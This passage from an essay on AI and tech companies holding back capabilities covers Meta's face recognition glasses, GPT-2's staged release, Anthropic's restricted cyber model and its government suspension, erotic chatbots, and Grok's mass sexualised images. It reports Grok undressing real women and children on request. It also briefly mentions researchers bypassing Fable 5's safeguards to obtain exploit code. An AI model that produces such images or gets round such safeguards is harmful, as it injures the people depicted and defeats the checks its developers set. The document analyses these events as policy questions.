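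Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the company best placed to identify strangers by their faces. By 2017 it had a prototype, a device worn on an engineer's head that could name the people around him, according to a New York Times account quoted in Schneier's *On Technologies for Automatic Facial Recognition* (2023). Meta didn't release it. IAPP's *Facebook, Google may have unreleased biometrics capabilities* (2023) reports that in 2021 Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that this kind of face recognition was "hugely controversial" and that access to it should be debated with the public. Later in 2021 Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook, citing growing public concern.

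Facebook kept the underlying technology, however. In her book on Clearview, Hill writes that Facebook "could afford to bide its time until some other company broke through" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2023). If she is right, Facebook was practising an unusual kind of conditional restraint, waiting for another company to take the blame for going first.

In 2024 two Harvard students connected a pair of Meta's camera glasses to a commercial face search tool and identified strangers on the Boston subway. Meta and its partner EssilorLuxottica reportedly sold more than seven million pairs of the glasses in 2025.

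On 13 February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta planned to add face recognition, known internally as "Name Tag", to the glasses, possibly that year. Engineers had considered two versions, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026). One would recognise only people connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms, and the other could identify anyone with a public account. An internal memo recommended launching in a "dynamic political environment", when campaigners who would normally attack Meta would be busy with other things.

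The memo made the reaction worse. EPIC (2026), a privacy group in Washington, asked the Federal Trade Commission that same day to keep the feature off the market. Three senators wrote to Meta in March (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They accepted that face recognition could help blind people but asked how Meta would get consent from every passer-by. In April, 75 organisations called the feature "a red line society must not cross" in a letter to Meta published by the ACLU of Massachusetts (2026). They said no opt-out or design change could make it acceptable.

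That is a strong claim, since a version limited to friends sounds harmless and would help people who forget names. But glasses can't tell who is a friend until they have analysed the face. They would have to make a faceprint of every passer-by in view, including people who have never used Meta's products, and then discard the ones that don't match. Unlike the wearer's friends, passers-by can't consent in advance. How much this matters depends on whether the discarded faceprints are really deleted.

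In June, WIRED reported finding dormant face recognition code in the phone app that runs Meta's smart glasses, an app people had downloaded some 50 million times. According to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026), the code had been there since January and could store faces it didn't recognise on the wearer's phone. EFF examined the app and confirmed the finding. Meta removed the code within two days of the report but denied that the report was the reason. It says it has made no final decision about face recognition. EFF concluded that people need enforceable privacy law, including a right to sue, because they can't rely on a company's goodwill.

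The pressure has continued. In September parents in Illinois and California sued Meta, alleging that it had taken children's photographs from Facebook and Instagram for its face recognition software. Meta told WIRED that the suit was "without merit", according to AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*. In October two senators gave the company until 25 November to answer questions about the glasses in general, according to *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* (Mangalam, 2026). Governments are also interested in using the technology themselves. *Senators Markey, Merkley, Colleagues Sound the Alarm on Homeland Security Proposal*, from Senator Merkley's office, describes opposition to a Department of Homeland Security plan for biometric glasses.

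### What the refusals bought

FindFace appeared about five years after Schmidt's statement, and most people first heard of Clearview nearly nine years after it. Google does not deserve credit for all of that delay, because a start-up in 2011 would have struggled to build a good face search whatever Google did. In US government tests, the share of searches that failed to find a person who was in the database fell from 4% in 2014 to 0.2% in 2018, around the time Clearview was finding its first customers. Small companies seem to have entered the market when the technology became good and cheap, as one would expect if Google's refusal had no effect on them.

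Google's refusal probably delayed face search for the general public. Google had the pictures, the engineers and a search page that hundreds of millions of people used. If it had added face search in 2012, even at 50% accuracy, ordinary people could have looked up strangers years before most police forces could. Instead, the public got the tool through specialist sites, and police got it from a company few people had heard of. The delay was a real benefit, though we can't know how long Google would have kept face search running through the lawsuits.

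There is better evidence that people came to see the tool as out of bounds. Hill described it in 2020 as having been "taboo" until Clearview. The company had worked in near secrecy, and six years later someone at Meta thought it wise to launch while critics were distracted. Such caution suggests that the norm had some force. But both companies also had legal reasons to be careful. The websites Clearview copied from forbade scraping, and Meta had paid heavily for its earlier use of faceprints. It is also unclear whether Google created the taboo, since many people would have found face search creepy without Schmidt's influence.

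One way to distinguish a norm from a fear of lawsuits is to compare how a company behaves under different laws. In 2018 Google's Arts & Culture app began matching users' selfies to faces in paintings, but not in Illinois or Texas, which both had biometric privacy laws. A norm against the feature would have applied everywhere, so the laws evidently explain why Google left those states out. But matching a selfie to a painting is much less objectionable than naming a stranger, and a company might feel bound by a norm against only the latter. Internal documents would be better evidence. They would support a norm if they showed that Facebook's executives in 2012 worried about what Google and the public would think of them, and not just about legal costs and accuracy.

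Legislators made little use of whatever delay the refusal caused. Congress passed no general law on face recognition between 2011 and 2020, and it still hasn't. The refusal may even have contributed to this, because without a popular product there was no scandal to force a vote. That outcome is close to what Schmidt had wanted when he worried about sweeping laws. A developer that holds something back to give lawmakers time would do better to tell them what it has built and ask them to act.

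Smart glasses may soon provide a clearer test of whether developers share a norm against identifying strangers. Google is now working on its own pair, and *Google's Smart Glasses Could Fix A Major Privacy Issue For The Public* (Stinson, 2026) describes how they could address the fear of being recorded without knowing it. If Meta launches Name Tag and its rivals still refuse to identify strangers where the law allows it, that would be good evidence of such a norm. If they follow Meta within a year or so, they were probably waiting for someone else to go first.

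## Withholding a finished model: GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Google withheld its face search indefinitely. A developer can also announce a finished model and hold it back only until people have had time to prepare. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text, and Anthropic did it in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Both companies expected others to have the same ability before long, so neither thought it could stop the ability from spreading.

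### Four sizes of GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model could continue an opening line for a page or more, and on familiar subjects such as Brexit about half of its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared, including writing misleading news, impersonating others online and automating abuse, spam and phishing. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, its training data and its training code.

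OpenAI knew some researchers could reproduce GPT-2. It hoped that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what researchers should publish. It called the decision an experiment and was "not sure that it is the right decision today". In May it adopted what it called a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and watching how people used them. The versions differed in their number of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

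| 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | OpenAI's reasons for releasing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Researchers could experiment with a weak version |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Many others could already train a model this good |
| August | 774 million | 50% | It had found useful applications and no malicious ones |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | It was only slightly more convincing than the August version |

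Four research groups studied the larger versions before the public could use them. In Cornell's study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though some of the samples were hand-picked. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. The University of Oregon looked for biases in the model, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could detect its writing.

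GPT-2's text turned out to be hard to detect reliably. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but a detector with 95% accuracy can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. If it is right 95% of the time about both human and machine writing, and it checks a million posts of which a thousand are machine-written, it will catch 950 of those and wrongly flag almost 50,000 posts by people. OpenAI thought a detector in real use would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

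When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse, while admitting it couldn't see everything. It also relied on Cornell's credibility scores, which were 6.07 out of 10 for the May version, 6.72 for August's and 6.91 for the full model. The last increase was small, so withholding the full model no longer offered much protection. But a developer that compares each version only with the one before can end up releasing, in small steps, something it would have refused to release all at once.

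### The students who didn't wait

By late August 2019 anyone could download a replica of the full GPT-2 model, which OpenAI was still withholding. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how two master's students at Brown University, with no experience of language modelling, reproduced the model with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They adapted the code of a similar model and rebuilt the training data from OpenAI's description of it. Their replica did about as well as the original on most tests. OpenAI, like Google with face recognition, had withheld the product but published much of the method.

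The students thought releasing their copy would make people safer, because large language models were the best tools for detecting text that such models had generated. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI's decision was slowing this defensive research more than it was slowing replication.

Other developers did follow OpenAI, however. In August OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, decided not to release the large version. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of their own model, Grover, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator. A norm seems to have begun forming within six months of the original refusal. It still couldn't keep a full-size model from the public, because it took only one group that disagreed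 to release one.

### Publicity stunt or rehearsal?

Many researchers thought that OpenAI was exaggerating. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academics who work on language had reacted largely negatively, complaining that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract press attention. VentureBeat reported that Anima Anandkumar, a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, called the approach counterproductive. The Gradient's *OpenAI* argued that openness protects people better than secrecy does. It gave the example of Photoshop, which could have done great harm by faking photographs, but few people are fooled for long because everyone knows about it.

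OpenAI got publicity, and the absence of known misuse suggests that it overestimated the danger of this model. But it also spent nine months studying the model with outsiders and publishing results, including some that showed weaknesses in its own detector, which a company that only wanted publicity had little reason to do.

The better defence is that OpenAI was practising for more dangerous models. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many examples of how to handle high-stakes research and would have to create them itself (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). Others quoted in the article partly agreed. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release achieved little because GPT-2 was so easy to copy, but said it might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute,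 applauded the gradual process but questioned "all the fanfare".

Clark and Dario Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement and later helped found Anthropic, which faced a similar decision with Mythos Preview. Rehearsing such a decision with a fairly harmless model has a drawback, though, because people who remember a false alarm may discount the next warning.

### Closed and open models after GPT-2

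Releasing a model in steadily larger sizes did not become standard practice. In 2020 OpenAI kept GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, on its own computers and sold access to it, and most leading American developers now do the same with their best models. This lets a developer monitor use, block customers and withdraw a model. Selling access is also how the companies make money, so the practice is poor evidence of restraint.

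Other developers have published their models' weights, the learned parameters that let anyone with enough computing power run a model and remove its safeguards. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA only to approved researchers. Somebody leaked them online within about a week, and that July Meta let the public download the next version. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have since published the weights of very capable models, and in 2025 OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

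The Stanford report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral board, rather than the developer, decide who gets early access in a staged release. Researchers who depend on a company for access may be reluctant to publish unfavorable findings about its model, and a board could reassure them that they wouldn't lose access for doing so.

### The unilateralist's curse

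The Brown students meant well, but if their release had been dangerous, it would have been a clear example of the unilateralist's curse, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

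The curse arises whenever any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody. Each person's estimate of the benefits and harms contains some error, and whether the step is taken depends on the most favourable estimate. So the group acts too often, even if its members are all careful, well-meaning and right on average.

Suppose five developers each have a model that would be dangerous to release, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one releases its model is about 67%. Adding more developers raises that chance, but would lower it if release required a majority to agree.

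| Developers | Chance of a mistaken release if any one can decide | Chance if a majority must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 6% |
| 9 | 87% | 2% |

To get the risk for five developers back down to 20% without a vote, each would have to cut its own chance of error to about 4%. Real developers' errors aren't fully independent, because the companies use similar tests and hire from the same universities. If developers always made the same mistakes, the risk would be 20% however many there were. The true risk is probably between 20% and the figure for fully independent errors.

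Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to what the others think, either by discussing the decision first or by treating the others' restraint as evidence that they themselves have missed something. A developer that is about to release what four capable rivals have withheld should at least find out why. This is difficult in practice, as OpenAI found with GPT-2. Talking to the other groups with copies of the model meant being candid about proprietary systems, and it was often unclear whom to contact. A rival may also be holding back for commercial reasons, in which case its restraint is not evidence of danger.

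The curse also works in reverse when any one of several parties can block a release. The most pessimistic party then decides, so good releases get blocked too often. If five parties each independently have a 20% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, at least one of them will block it 67% of the time.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in a system known for its security. If malicious users had this ability, attacks on hospitals, banks and power grids could become much more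 common.

The same skill is useful for defence, so Anthropic gave the model to defenders first. Its eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Everyone else had to wait, but Willison, a developer outside the programme, found the risks credible and called the extra time for defenders "a reasonable trade-off" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*.

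A short delay is worth more with Claude Mythos Preview than it was with GPT-2. OpenAI's delay gave people time to talk and study, but it couldn't make readers immune to fake text. Once a maintainer repairs a software flaw and users install the update, the flaw stays fixed whatever rivals release later, so the restriction on Mythos Preview could succeed even if it lasted only a few months. Partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, but Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the bottleneck had moved to checking, reporting and fixing them. The number of flaws found therefore overstates how much safer the delay had made people.

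Anthropic also had to decide whose software to protect first. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. But it expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools. A private company was choosing the first two hundred, several of which were among the richest companies in the world. Anthropic had suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run this work, an idea close to the Stanford report's neutral board.

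Anthropic gave safety as its reason for restricting Claude Mythos Preview, but it may also have lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone. When it released a successor to the public in June, it planned to include the new model in subscriptions for only two weeks, then remove it until the company had more capacity.

### How long the restriction lasted

Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public nine weeks after the April announcement. On 2 June it had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 9 June, says the company's safeguards were now "robust enough". It's hard to reconcile these statements, and no outside body had to approve the change.

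Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 was limited to selected partners. On Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers screened for requests about cyberattacks and most of biology and chemistry, and passed them to an older, weaker model. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round the safeguards generally, and didn't find one. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

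So Anthropic lifted its restriction on the model but kept most of its restriction on the dangerous skill. In November's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic still offered its strongest cybersecurity model only to vetted users. By then more users could qualify, because in October Anthropic had opened a programme in which security teams could apply for one of three levels of access.

On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. On 26 June, 80 days after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) adds that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks, and that it did not produce a full working attack on either of two web browsers. OpenAI released it to the public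 on 9 July, also with safeguards, so the defenders had about three months before another company released a comparable model to the public.

### The government steps in

Until June 2026, the companies decided whether to release these models. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to powerful new models. The signed order allows up to 30 days of government access before a developer gives the model to its other trusted partners, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to require a licence or advance clearance. Its opening lines say that the United States leads in AI partly because it refuses to "stifle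 this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a different power and applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

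Researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Concern was reasonable because the two models were the same underneath, so only the safeguards separated a public product from one that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell widely.

Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had exposed only routine skills. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws in its tests, and that every model it tried could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so others could test them. It also warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything. If Anthropic was right about the evidence, one cautious party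 with a veto had blocked a product that was safe enough, which is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse.

Anthropic had publicly asked for the government to have the power to block unsafe models. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects to the way officials used that power in this order, not to the power itself. The company wanted a process set out in statute, with clear rules and technical evidence, but the letter it received gave no details of the security concern.

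The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days, with a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power to help test them. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

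OpenAI's case was gentler. In late June two White House offices asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6, the first such request the US government had made before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had expected to release the model in stages, but not for the government to approve each customer and limit the number to about 20, Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports. OpenAI complied but said such a process shouldn't become the norm, because it kept the best tools from users, including those who defend computer systems. Anthropic had made nearly the opposite argument in April, when it restricted its model to give defenders a head start.

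The limited release lasted 13 days, while government experts ran more tests. A source told Axios that the administration had then given OpenAI approval, but a White House official denied it: "No such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026). Legally, the official was right about OpenAI. But OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after the government had forced its main rival to withdraw two models, so it had good reason to think that refusing would harm it.

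OpenAI's delay is therefore a doubtful example of proactive restraint, because the company didn't want it, even though no law required it. Under the framework, developers had little idea what officials would ask for next. In August, when OpenAI paused some of its model work over safety concerns, the government still hadn't published the details of its review process, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

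## Erotic chatbots, AI companions and AI that seems conscious: declining where people disagree

Anthropic and OpenAI could defend holding back their strongest models by saying that attackers might use them against hospitals and power grids. A company that won't let its chatbot write erotica for adults can't make that argument. Erotica is legal for adults in most countries, and most of the risk falls on the user who asked for it. Many people see nothing wrong with it while many others find it degrading, and safety tests won't settle that disagreement.

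The company still knows things nobody else does, which is one of the usual reasons for declining. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With about 800 million weekly users, that comes to 1.2 million people, and only OpenAI could count them. The company's staff may also simply not want to make such a product.

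John Stuart Mill made the classic case for letting adults decide in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that society may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. But Mill was writing about coercion, and a company that declines to sell erotica coerces nobody. Because its customers can find plenty elsewhere, the company needs less justification than a government would to ban it, but its refusal also protects fewer people. The worry about unelected developers setting norms is still stronger here than with cyberattacks, because the company is taking a side in a dispute about sexual morality.

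### OpenAI's plan for verified adults

In August 2025 an interviewer asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for an example of a temptation the company had resisted. 404 Media reports that he paused for five seconds, then said the company hadn't "put a sex bot avatar in ChatGPT yet".

On 14 October Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer "erotica for verified adults" from December. In the post, quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary*, he wrote that OpenAI had made the chatbot "pretty restrictive" out of concern for users' mental health, and that this had made it less useful or enjoyable for many people without such problems. When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to how society treats R-rated films. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, describes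 his tone as defiant.

The film comparison is a good argument for an age limit but a weaker answer to the worry about dependence, because a film ends after two hours and is the same for everyone, while a chatbot remembers its user and adapts. Altman's principle also suited OpenAI's finances. An expert on dating chatbots quoted in *Dating chatbot expert* (O'Brien, 2025) thought subscriptions were earning too little and that erotica would bring "quick money".

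OpenAI did not launch adult mode in December, and it also missed its next target, the first quarter of 2026. In March a spokesperson said the company still believed in "treating adults like adults" but had work that mattered to more users, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. Later that month OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to pushback from those three groups. OpenAI itself said it was refocusing on other products, TechSpot reports. It also wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) noted that in September the feature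 still had no launch date and ChatGPT was still refusing requests for erotica.

OpenAI has never said that erotica for adults is wrong, so it could revive the plan whenever it has a research or business reason to. It seems to have been swayed more by people with influence over the company than by the public. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that investors became alarmed after a scandal at a rival, xAI, and that other large technology companies were also retreating from AI pornography, even though demand was booming. If so, the scandal at xAI did more to restrain OpenAI than any company's good example had.

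### Microsoft declines and xAI goes ahead

Nine days after Altman's announcement, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told a conference that erotica was "just not a service we're going to provide", CNBC reported. He expected other companies to build it, as Eric Schmidt had with face recognition.

This refusal comes closest to leading public opinion, because no lawsuit or outcry had forced Microsoft to take this position and Suleyman had been warning about AI companions since August. But Microsoft gave up little by refusing. It sells much of its AI to employers, who have little use for an erotic chatbot, and it owned about 27% of OpenAI, so it stood to profit if OpenAI sold one.

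xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had already gone the other way. In July 2025 it added animated companions to the app for its chatbot, Grok. The best known, Ani, was a flirtatious anime character who would strip to her underwear once a user had talked to her enough. In August xAI gave its image and video generator a "Spicy" mode that allowed nudity. Musk later defended the rules with the same comparison as Altman, saying that Grok should allow about as much nudity of imaginary adults as an R-rated film. That is a reasonable position on imaginary adults, but users were soon making sexual images of real people.

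### Grok and the people in the pictures

Users of X, the social network that xAI owned, could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok's account to change it. Grok then posted the result publicly. On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Many users had asked it to undress women and children.

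The newspaper and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk sued in 2023, each estimated how many images were sexual.

| | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | A random 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January |
| People counted | Women | Women, men and children |
| Share that were sexualised | At least 41% | About 65% |
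| Estimated total | 1.8 million | Just over 3 million |
| Sexualised images of children | No estimate | More than 23,000 |

The figure for children is scaled up from 101 images, about 0.5% of the sample, to all the images Grok made in those eleven days. With so few cases, chance alone could put it off by about a fifth in either direction. The group also counted swimwear as sexual, so some of the images may have been legal. Neither method could tell whether the person shown had agreed, but even the lower total is very large.

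Grok seems to have made sexual deepfakes much more common, even though software for undressing people in photographs had existed for years. One of the largest forums for such deepfakes held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, and Grok produced many times that number of images in days. An existing capability can do far more harm once a large company offers it free, makes it easy to use and builds it into a social network where the victims' friends will see the results. The replaceability argument, which xAI could have used to say that Grok added nothing new, leaves out this difference because it treats a capability as either available or not.

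Musk held that anyone who used Grok to make illegal material should face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. But the user only typed a request, while xAI had built the tool, set its limits and published its output. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

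Governments reacted within days. Indonesia blocked Grok, India demanded a review of its technology, and France widened an existing investigation of X, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation in January, as did the European Commission. The Commission is examining whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, according to its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported that the tool kept running in the United States with little government intervention.

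X limited image generation to paying users on 8 January. A week later it said Grok's account would no longer put real people in revealing clothing. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre attributed the change to pressure from European regulators. Grok's separate app and website still let people make sexual images in private. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found such images still on the platform. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited Reuters on findings that Grok still sexualised people even when users said the subjects hadn't consented. By then Ofcom was deciding whether X had broken the law.

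xAI's restrictions were therefore a late and partial response to regulators. Hardly anyone defended the images, and the norm against exposing people without their consent was strong enough to produce an outcry in several continents at once. It still didn't stop the company from building the feature.

The EU's ban on nudification took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers realistic video and audio as well as images, and carries the same maximum fines as the ban on scraping faces (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026). Eighty-one members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools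 takes effect*, 2026).

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule. The Digital Services Act already required X to look for risks in its service, and in three annual reports X never mentioned Grok as a risk. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on its platform a "low risk item". She is right that a new ban won't help if nobody enforces it. But the Act leaves a gap because it governs platforms, and many nudification sites are far too small for its strictest duties.

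### Character.AI and the under-18s

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, or to imitations of famous ones, for as long as they like. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of intimate conversations with one of its chatbots. His mother sued the company that October. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. More families sued in September, and the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from Character.AI and six other companies. On 28 October two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

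The next day Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and gradually lower the limit. They could still make videos and stories with the characters. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators, and the timing leaves little doubt that it was responding to lawsuits and the threat of legislation. But no law required it to go that far, and it was giving up the main thing its product offered those users.

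Other companies took smaller steps. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026. In August, OpenAI began moving every user it could identify as under 18 to a version of ChatGPT without romantic language or implied feelings, according to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026). Both companies faced lawsuits of their own, so they may have been responding to the same pressure rather than to Character.AI's example. *OpenAI anunță schimbări pentru ChatGPT, după valul de procese intentate în SUA* (Jucan, 2026) connects OpenAI's changes to the wave of US lawsuits.

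The promises were also hard to keep. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reports that testers at Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found that some of the new protections didn't work as OpenAI had said. A teenager who leaves one chatbot can easily find another. Eight in ten British children now use chatbots, and both children and adults turn to them for companionship, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026).

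Withdrawing a companion can itself hurt people. In February 2023 Replika, an older companion app, removed erotic role-play after the Italian data protection authority acted against it. Many users grieved as if they had lost a partner, and moderators of a user forum posted links to suicide helplines. The company restored the feature for existing users the next month. This is Collingridge's dilemma on a personal scale, since a developer can decline to launch a companion and disappoint hardly anyone, but withdrawing it later can distress the people who depend on it most. Character.AI's gradual reduction was a sensible way to lessen that distress.

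Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026, but there is no good evidence that the restriction on minors was the cause. Minors had been less than 10% of its users by the company's own count. It had also spent two years fighting lawsuits over young users' deaths, and Google had hired away its founders in 2024.

### What the laws settle

California passed its companion-chatbot law, SB 243, before Character.AI acted. The governor, Gavin Newsom, signed it on 13 October 2025, the day before Altman announced his plans for erotica, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, but not to customer service bots. Their operators must:

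- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled
- have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users at risk to crisis services
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or encouraging them to have sex.

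Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 for each one, the kind of penalty that made the Illinois face recognition law effective. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires reminders and a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide.

Neither law bans AI companions for minors. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, saying it might unintentionally keep minors from using such products at all. Two weeks later, Character.AI came close to imposing that restriction on its own users. Legislators in both states acted where most people agree, such as on protecting children and not deceiving users, and left companies to decide whether to offer erotica to adults.

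### AI that seems conscious

Suleyman's objection to AI companions goes beyond sex. In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (2025), he argues that developers should not build AI that appears to be conscious, that is, to have experiences of its own. He thinks there is no evidence that today's systems are conscious. But people attribute minds to anything that talks, remembers and acts, and nobody can directly check whether another being has experiences. Some users will therefore come to believe that AI is conscious and campaign for it to have legal rights. He expects this to worsen delusions and dependence, divide society and distract from the welfare of people and animals.

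He lists what such a system would need: fluent language, an empathetic personality, a long memory, claims to have experiences, a sense of self, apparent desires, the ability to set goals, and freedom to act on them. He wrote that developers could combine all of these within two or three years without any breakthrough. But most of these features also make an assistant useful, and he doesn't want to give them up. He draws the line roughly as follows.

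| He would keep | He would leave out |
|---|---|
| Memory of earlier conversations | Claims to have had experiences |
| A supportive personality | Claims to feel shame, guilt or jealousy |
| Planning and pursuing a user's goals | A desire to compete, or to live independently of people |
| Warnings about the system's limits | Claims to suffer |

He also suggests building in moments that break the illusion and remind users what they are talking to, perhaps by law.

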